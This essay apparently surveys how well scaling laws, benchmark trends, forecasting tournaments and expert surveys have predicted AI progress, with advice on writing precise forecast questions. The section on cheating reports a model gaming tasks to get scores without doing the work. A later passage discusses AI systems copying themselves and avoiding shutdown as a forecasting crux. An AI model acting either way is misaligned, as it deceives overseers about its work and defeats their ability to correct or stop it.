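The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two of OpenAI's attempts to predict GPT-4's performance in advance. Shortly after training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Before training ended, it also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power. OpenAI reports that both predictions were accurate, except on one group of HumanEval problems.

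The method for HumanEval makes use of the same arithmetic as the 20-step example. If accuracy is p to the power L, then

−log(accuracy) = L × (−log p)

so if −log p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in computing power, −log(accuracy) does too. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind,

−average of log(pass rate) = a × C⁻ᵏ

where C is computing power and a and k are constants. Suppose a tenfold increase lifts a score from 10% to 23%. The formula then predicts 39%, 55% and 68% for the next three tenfold increases. What looks like a sudden rise on an ordinary chart is a straight line on a chart with logarithms on both axes.

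OpenAI could apply this method only to problems that its small models sometimes solved, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method therefore cannot predict performance on problems that no small model can solve, which is where a new ability would show up.

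Even a correct prediction of the average log pass rate doesn't determine the average score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its average log pass rate is the same as if it solved both 10% of the time, but its average score is 50.5% instead of 10%. OpenAI also gave no probabilities or ranges, so nobody can calculate how surprised it should have been by the group it got wrong.

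OpenAI conceded that some abilities were still hard to predict. Its example was a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at it, but GPT-4 did much better.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such trends hold. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or suddenly improved. Small changes in the experiment also affected the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but moved up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details.

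Researchers at Apple were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of curve to twelve benchmarks and predicted larger models' scores with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on school mathematics problems. But the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much computing power as the models used to fit the curve, while OpenAI had extrapolated a thousandfold. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, so they were predicting how a score would continue once it had started to rise, which is easier than predicting when it would start.

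A more flexible method may predict scores better than any single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's scores from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims to predict when some abilities will appear during a single training run. The paper describes a warning sign that comes before the ability. It fixed a rule for the delay between the two, then tested the rule on new training set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted range in 19 of 20 runs. Further experiments showed that the delay changed with the training settings, so the rule was wrong in general. Under the replacement rule, the sign comes about 84% of the way to the ability,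 so if it appears after 8,400 training steps, the ability should follow at about 10,000. The new rule passed its own blind test in all five runs, but a rule that was right only 70% of the time would do that about one time in six.

Most forecasters can't use these methods on the leading models, because they see neither the training run nor the smaller models that came before it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected public records on 62 AI systems. He found an estimate of training compute for only 8 of the 27 closed systems, whose weights aren't public, and for none of the closed systems released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. He chose the sample himself and doesn't claim it is complete, but it includes many of the systems that forecasters argue about.

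Outsiders can do more with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of them to estimate the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of training compute. It fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. The boundary still fit well on four of six benchmarks. On hard competition mathematics, however, it kept rising, so newer models scored higher with the same compute. A forecaster who had relied on compute alone would have underestimated progress in mathematics.

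### One benchmark or an index of many

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%, which raised the odds of solving a problem about fifteenfold. Over the whole of 2025, the score rose to 40.7%, which only doubled the odds. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, OpenAI's o1 led at the end of 2024 with 142 points, and GPT-5 reached 150 eight months later.

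The index combines so many benchmarks that a leap on one hardly moves it, so a forecaster will seldom be surprised by the index but often by a single benchmark. Predicting both helps her interpret a surprise. If FrontierMath scores leap while the index stays on its trend, she has probably learned something about AI's ability in mathematics or about the test. If the index leaps too, she may be underestimating the pace of AI progress overall.

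The index is also better for detecting a change in the trend. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of a little under 8. An update in September 2026 puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Forecasters can easily find a break in a trend if they choose its date after seeing the data, so later scores are a fairer test. From its January 2026 level, the top score would have reached about 159 by early September at the old rate and about 164 at the new one. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. If the index typically strays about 3 points from its trend, this result favours the faster rate by about 18 to 1. That is good evidence that the speed-up lasted, although the 3-point figure is only an assumption.

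The choice of scale can also affect whether a trend bends. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gain on MMLU went with a gain of about the same size on MMLU-Pro. The gain on MMLU-Pro was about 1.3 times as large in percentage points, and twice as large in logarithms of the score. Someone who joined the two tests into one series could see either steady progress or an acceleration in the same six models, depending on the scale. A forecaster who expects "faster progress" should specify which scale they mean.

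She should also name the success rate when she forecasts a time horizon. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon should have grown by a little under 0.6 doublings in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a summary of METR's data, the 50% horizon went from 4.9 hours to 12, or 1.3 doublings. The 80% horizon went from 49 minutes to 70, or 0.5 doublings. The same model was far ahead of the trend on one measure and slightly behind it on the other. (The confidence intervals are so wide that both differences could be noise.)

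### New versions of a test

Costa points out that a score depends on the benchmark and its version, the prompts and harness, the computing budget, the judge and the date, as well as the model. Any of these can change while the model stays the same, so a forecaster needs a clause for each.

In January 2026, METR began basing its time-horizon estimates on a larger set of tasks. According to METR (2026), the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly three and a half hours. A forecast of three hours for GPT-5 would have been too high on the old tasks and too low on the new ones. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR then corrected a statistical mistake in March, and its data file now gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5.

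The trend became steeper because older models moved down and newer ones moved up. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold even though no model had changed.

Costa found that converting between the versions with a fixed ratio doesn't work well. Among seven models tested on both, each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Measuring such a relationship to within 10% would take about 31 models.

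So Nora's forecast for the end of 2026 should say "on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks". She also needs a rule in case METR replaces them. She could adjust METR's new figure by the change in its estimate for one model, named in the forecast, that METR has tested on both versions. She should pick a model close to the level she expects, because the adjustment differs so much between models. To compare a Time Horizon 1.1 figure with one from the old tasks, she would divide it by 1.55 if she used GPT-5, but by only 1.11 if she used Opus 4.5.

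Epoch AI made a similar change in June 2026, when it replaced FrontierMath with a corrected second version and cut the hardest tier, Tier 4, from 50 problems to 43. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4. That score isn't directly comparable with a forecast about the original 50 problems, because a model that correctly solved a problem would have lost the point if the original answer was wrong. Nora should say whether corrections count. Accepting them makes sense because she wants to predict mathematical ability rather than mistakes in an answer key, but then her distribution has to allow for a score near 100%.

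Results can change after publication too. Epoch AI first reported a final 2025 score of 66.3% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%. A clause such as "as published on 31 January" settles which figure counts.

### Harnesses, budgets and cheating

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

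The first figure is better for comparing models, and the foundation treats it as the like-for-like score. The second is closer to what a user could get out of the model with the right software. The best score in July was about 30%. A forecaster who expected it to reach 60% in September would have been nearly right by one figure and far too low by the other. Nora should write "with the standard harness" if she wants to forecast the trend across models, or "with any harness, as long as no person helps" if she wants to forecast what AI can do. She could also forecast both.

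Nora's budget clause should limit the number of attempts and the amount of computing. Otherwise, she is forecasting how much companies will spend as well as how good their models are. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and needs only one success, ten attempts give it a 65% chance. Krajewski and colleagues found that the pass rate on programming problems follows a predictable curve as the number of attempts grows, so a company can raise its score just by allowing more attempts. She could write "one submission per problem, at no more than $100 each".

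Cheating can change a score even more than the harness does. In June 2026 METR gave the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated by getting the score for a task without doing the work. The highest figure is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or some 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

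No forecast could be narrow enough to be useful and still cover all three. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR normally uses both software and human reviewers to look for cheating. Nora can therefore rely on METR to identify it, but she has to decide beforehand how to count it. Counting it as failure makes sense if she cares about useful work. Someone who worries about models breaking rules might want a separate forecast of how often they cheat. The forecast also needs a clause about the judge, because some benchmarks use another AI model to grade the answers, and Costa cites evidence that replacing that model can change the scores of the same answers.

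### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR calculates a model's time horizon by plotting the model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled person, fitting an S-shaped curve, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the longest task, where METR has no data. The estimate then depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's measured performance.

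METR's tasks have reached this point, so its May 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview was only a lower limit of 16 hours. Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence that few of the tasks are very long.

The other risk is that METR publishes nothing. It needs at least one or two weeks for each model and says it may skip some entirely. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. According to Metavert, the page showed no updates between 8 May and 6 October, and METR published its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate post.

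Nora therefore needs a deadline and a fallback measure. She could set the deadline at 31 January 2027 and count anything METR publishes by then, whether or not it appears on the main page. The fallback could be the 80% time horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February, and at a doubling time of 131 days the figure would be about six hours by the end of December. METR has many tasks of that length, so it should still be able to measure the 80% horizon when the 50% horizon is too long to measure. Nora has to give the fallback its own probabilities now, because if she waits until the first measure fails, she will already know a good deal about the result.

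A forecaster who draws on several sources may still be relying on one test. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his records came from METR's current tasks. If something is wrong with those tasks, most of the results will be wrong in the same direction.

### When to void a question

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, lower than most forecasters in the AI Digest survey had expected. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling. It doubted that flawed problems had held scores down, because the share of flawed problems was then estimated at 5% to 10%.

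In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything else might have scored only 84%. The actual limit is less clear, because models had together passed 87% of the problems, which must include some of the flawed ones. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, so a few models may have remembered answers that the tests would accept. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed.

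If forecasters void a question whenever an audit finds serious errors in the benchmark, they will discard many of the results that look like slow progress. This is because people tend to audit a benchmark when scores stop rising, and OpenAI audited only problems that models were failing. Those who expected fast progress will then seem more accurate than they were.

Voiding a question because a test has become too easy has the opposite effect. If Nora voids her forecast when METR can't measure horizons above 16 hours, she will keep only the results from slow years. A forecaster who confidently predicted a 100-hour horizon could never get credit for it.

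A forecaster can fairly void a question only for a reason unrelated to the answer, for example because the organisation that runs the benchmark has closed. If the test is too easy, she should use her fallback or score the forecast against the lower limit that the test can still establish.

The best rule for flawed problems is usually to remove them and score the rest, but this can change scores a lot. Removing the 82 flawed problems from SWE-bench Verified leaves 418. A model with 80.9% on the full set would score about 97% on those 418 if it had failed all the flawed problems, and about 77% if it had passed them all. Nora can't work out the new score from the headline figure, so her clause should require results for each problem. It should also require the auditors to check problems that models pass as well as those they fail, because removing only failures would raise every score.

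## Tournaments and surveys: how stated expectations fared

Even a careful forecaster gets only a few scored results a year. Tournaments and surveys collect forecasts from hundreds of people, so organisers can compare experts with generalists and optimists with sceptics. But the participants all predict the same few events, so one unusual result can make nearly everyone wrong.

### A contest that closed on the day of the breakthrough

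In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. For each of four benchmarks, entrants gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years.

One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition maths problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The entrants' central forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they thought a score above 20% very unlikely. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model got about 68%, which they had also thought very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, and somewhat slower on a test of whether models still recognise images altered to fool them.

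The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on 30 June itself. If Google had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the entrants' forecast would have been slightly too high. They still underestimated the pace of progress, since they had expected a score above 50% only in 2025. But a score on a fixed date can depend heavily on when one company announces a result. Also forecasting the year in which a score will pass 50% makes the assessment less sensitive to a single day.

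Steinhardt asked whether AI progress had really been surprising or the forecasters had been bad. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, so some entrants may have looked more confident than they were. But Eli Lifland, an entrant who hadn't reached that limit, had published a MATH forecast that was further off than the group's. He later thought it 90% likely that the 50.3% result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

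Steinhardt had also paid a team of experienced forecasters, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and let them use a probability distribution of any shape. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too aggressive. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, but none had registered a forecast that could be used to check this.

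Many capable people were surprised, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the median forecast of 12.7%. The very low probability given to much higher scores is harder to defend. Hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH by 2021, and scores on new benchmarks can jump once people start working on them. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked up cases like this could have kept the same median and still given a score of 50% a few chances in a hundred.

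Hypermind's forecasters made a less excusable mistake in their forecasts for June 2023. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%. They had four more weeks to update their forecasts after that, but the result still fell far outside the group's distribution.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the same date. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results near the middle are encouraging but don't prove much. A well-calibrated forecaster would get both results inside her 80% ranges 64% of the time. One whose 80% ranges contain the answer only half the time would do so 25% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favor of good calibration is about 2.6.

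He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. He had expected gains from larger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning. By his later estimate, larger models and better reasoning had both helped. But he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data of every kind, and he hadn't considered that the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva (the record-holder used 1.5 billion tokens and Minerva used 26 billion). The first omission made his forecast too low and the second made it too high, so the errors partly cancelled out.

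### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

A much larger tournament in 2022 also had questions on MATH and MMLU. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They worked through four stages of discussion between June and October. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

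By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row covers the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
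| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad gold had a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts, who had given it almost the same probability as Paul Christiano did in his bet that year.

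The four results aren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores together. Multiplying the ratios gives 65 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence. If the four results count as only one or two independent ones, the ratio is between about 3 and 8, which is still decent evidence that the experts had a more accurate view of AI progress.

Some of the difference may have come from following the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva had reached 50.3% at around the time they answered, so their forecast left almost no room for two more years of progress. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them had heard of Minerva. One participant's notes mentioned the Hypermind contest as a reason not to underestimate progress, and by the final stage the superforecasters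 had raised their forecasts, but they still gave the eventual MATH score less than a 10% chance.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. The experts' larger errors on climate questions help explain how they could do better on AI without doing better overall. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

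The specialists predicted more change than the generalists in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI results could justify trusting the AI experts more, but the results from both fields don't show that specialists generally forecast better than generalists.

Individual participants, including superforecasters, also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

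One of the tournament's questions for 2030 could distinguish the groups more sharply. The question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. The experts will outscore the superforecasters by 3.2 bits if he does, while the superforecasters will lead by only 0.12 bits if he doesn't. It is clear who decides the answer, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's definition of AGI as well as the technology.

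### Good medians in the AI Digest survey

Participants in the AI Digest survey for 2025 did better on benchmarks, forecasting over a much shorter horizon. The organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, recruited people through social media, a mailing list and their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The 421 respondents could skip any question. For each one they answered, they gave a median and could add a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. The table compares their medians with the results and includes Epoch AI's count of how many ranges contained the answer.

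| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
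| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI may have counted the OSWorld ranges against its earlier figure of 66.3%.)

The median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, but it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The median of the responses submitted before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual score, while the median of those submitted afterwards was about 10 points above it.

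The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the 27-point gain that respondents expected to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, so the wrong starting point could account for about half of the miss. Some respondents had also reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

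The revenue question had the same problem, but it mattered less. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

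The median revenue forecast was wrong by nearly half, but 58% of the people who gave a range had included the actual figure, $30.4 billion, and so had considered it reasonably likely. Someone who looked only at the median would overstate how surprised respondents should have been.

Across all seven quantities, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the answer, which is close to ideal. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so this is weak evidence of good calibration. Also, only about 37% of the people who answered a question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more practised forecasters. The readers who answered Nicholas Carlini's questionnaire did far worse, since at most half of their 90% ranges for a programming contest could have been right.

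The survey also had four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Respondents' median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first two. In April 2025 it rewrote its rating system, dropping persuasion and changing how it measured biological and chemical risks.

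In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the persuasion question and the biological weapons question. Epoch AI later listed the biological weapons question as a yes, reasoning that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. If that question is voided, the group's median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14, comfortably better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If it counts as a yes, the average is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

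The respondents were unusually likely to expect powerful AI soon. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad consequences. People who expected these machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later (p = 0.39 for the small difference), so the year's benchmark results gave little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

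### A monthly panel and its forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel meant to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public completed at least one of the first three surveys. The experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. They earn about $167 for each monthly survey and can win prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. For most quantities, they give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

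Progress quickly overtook several of their forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

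The percentages make the miss look more dramatic than it was because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any model, so with many models tried, one could set the record by luck. The result is still evidence against the median forecast, but weaker evidence than the same percentage on a 500-problem test would be.

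The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That result exceeded the public's median forecast almost eight months before the end of the year.

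The experts had in effect predicted a slowdown. They expected the 50% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every 216 days. METR's own trend since 2023 was a doubling every 131 days, which would have taken the horizon from 1.5 hours to nearly six. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, but anyone who simply expected the trend to continue should have given a higher number.

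On mathematics, the median expert in mid-2025 expected the best FrontierMath score to be 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, although Epoch AI had by then corrected many of the problems. About 23% of the experts had given medians of 90% or more, which were closer to that score than the group's median was. Murphy and colleagues calculated that, across the first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

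The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show whether they change their minds. Panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them. The superforecasters may have learned more from AI progress because it contradicted their expectations more, but they may also have been moving towards the experts' published answers.

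One of the panel's most quotable figures, an average answer of 23% for "rapid" progress, was ambiguous. Panellists had to predict what the panel would say in 2030 about whether progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The figure could be read as a forecast that 23% of panellists would call progress rapid, or as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented the question.

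The Forecasting Research Institute later asked panellists when AI would beat superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that keeps the official list of superforecasters, had complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the panel's answers left out important nuance. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the wording matters because failing to find a difference between two groups is a weaker result than showing that one beats the other.

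### Outcomes that would change each side's mind

These surveys mostly show what people expected, and only indirectly what would change their minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried asking about that directly. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something similarly severe, and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

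Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read, argued and took part in video calls, and afterwards each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But their forecasts barely converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these had to resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute scored a question partly by its value of information, which depends on how much a person expects the answer to shift her forecast. In an example from the institute's notes, a forecaster gives a 3% chance to an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance to a deadly cyberattack before 2030. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the question about the attack has no value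 of information for her.

For a question to bring two people together on average, they also have to disagree about its answer. Suppose a worried participant gives catastrophe 20%, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a test will find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. She would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic gives catastrophe 0.1% and the finding 10%, and would move to 0.55% or 0.05%. Each expects her own forecast to stay the same on average. But the sceptic expects the worried participant to drop to

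0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%

and the worried participant expects the sceptic to rise to

0.5 × 0.55% + 0.5 × 0.05% = 0.3%

If both had given the finding the same probability, neither would expect the other to move at all.

One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

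That 5% partly reflects the choice of scale. A sceptic who goes from 0.12% to 1.2% raises her forecast tenfold but narrows the gap by only about one percentage point. The questions did a little better by another measure. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen.

The participants did not consider most AI capabilities or near-term economic effects to be strong cruxes. Both sides already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A large jump on a mathematics benchmark might therefore surprise both groups without bringing their views on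 catastrophe much closer. Sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make them more concerned, and several years without any would reassure the worried group.

The institute hopes that the answers in 2030 will show whose picture of AI is better. Those answers may not settle the argument about 2100, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

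### Two surprises in biology

Conditional forecasts are most useful when the condition comes true early. In a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory experiments.

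Most participants thought this capability wouldn't arrive until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had shown it by April 2025, in tests the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A second capability on the experts' list, writing good long answers about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

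The two median figures are consistent only if the experts thought an early result unlikely. If someone gives the AI result a 10% chance, her 0.3% has to satisfy

0.3% = 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × x

so her forecast without the result, x, is 0.17%. If she gave it more than a 20% chance, x would have to be negative. An expert with these numbers should have gone to about 1.5% when she heard about o3. She could resist if she had assumed that an AI able to pass the test would also be able to guide a beginner through real laboratory work, but in that case her condition had been about more than the test.

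A trial that summer measured the second ability more directly. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Seventy-seven forecasters predicted the share of novices who would complete all three tasks, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

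| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters had overestimated AI, virologists most of all. The percentages correspond to about four successes in the group with language models and five in the other. If the true success rate with language models were 27%, four or fewer successes would happen about one time in a million, so the median forecast was clearly too high. If the true rate were 10%, that result would happen about one time in ten. The trial shows that the models helped far less than most forecasters expected, but it can't rule out that they helped a little.

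The organisers then asked the forecasters about epidemic risk again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also said what they would believe if a repeat of the trial in 2026 went differently. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%, and if half of them succeeded it would be 1.3%. Anyone who runs the repeat can use these figures to check whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

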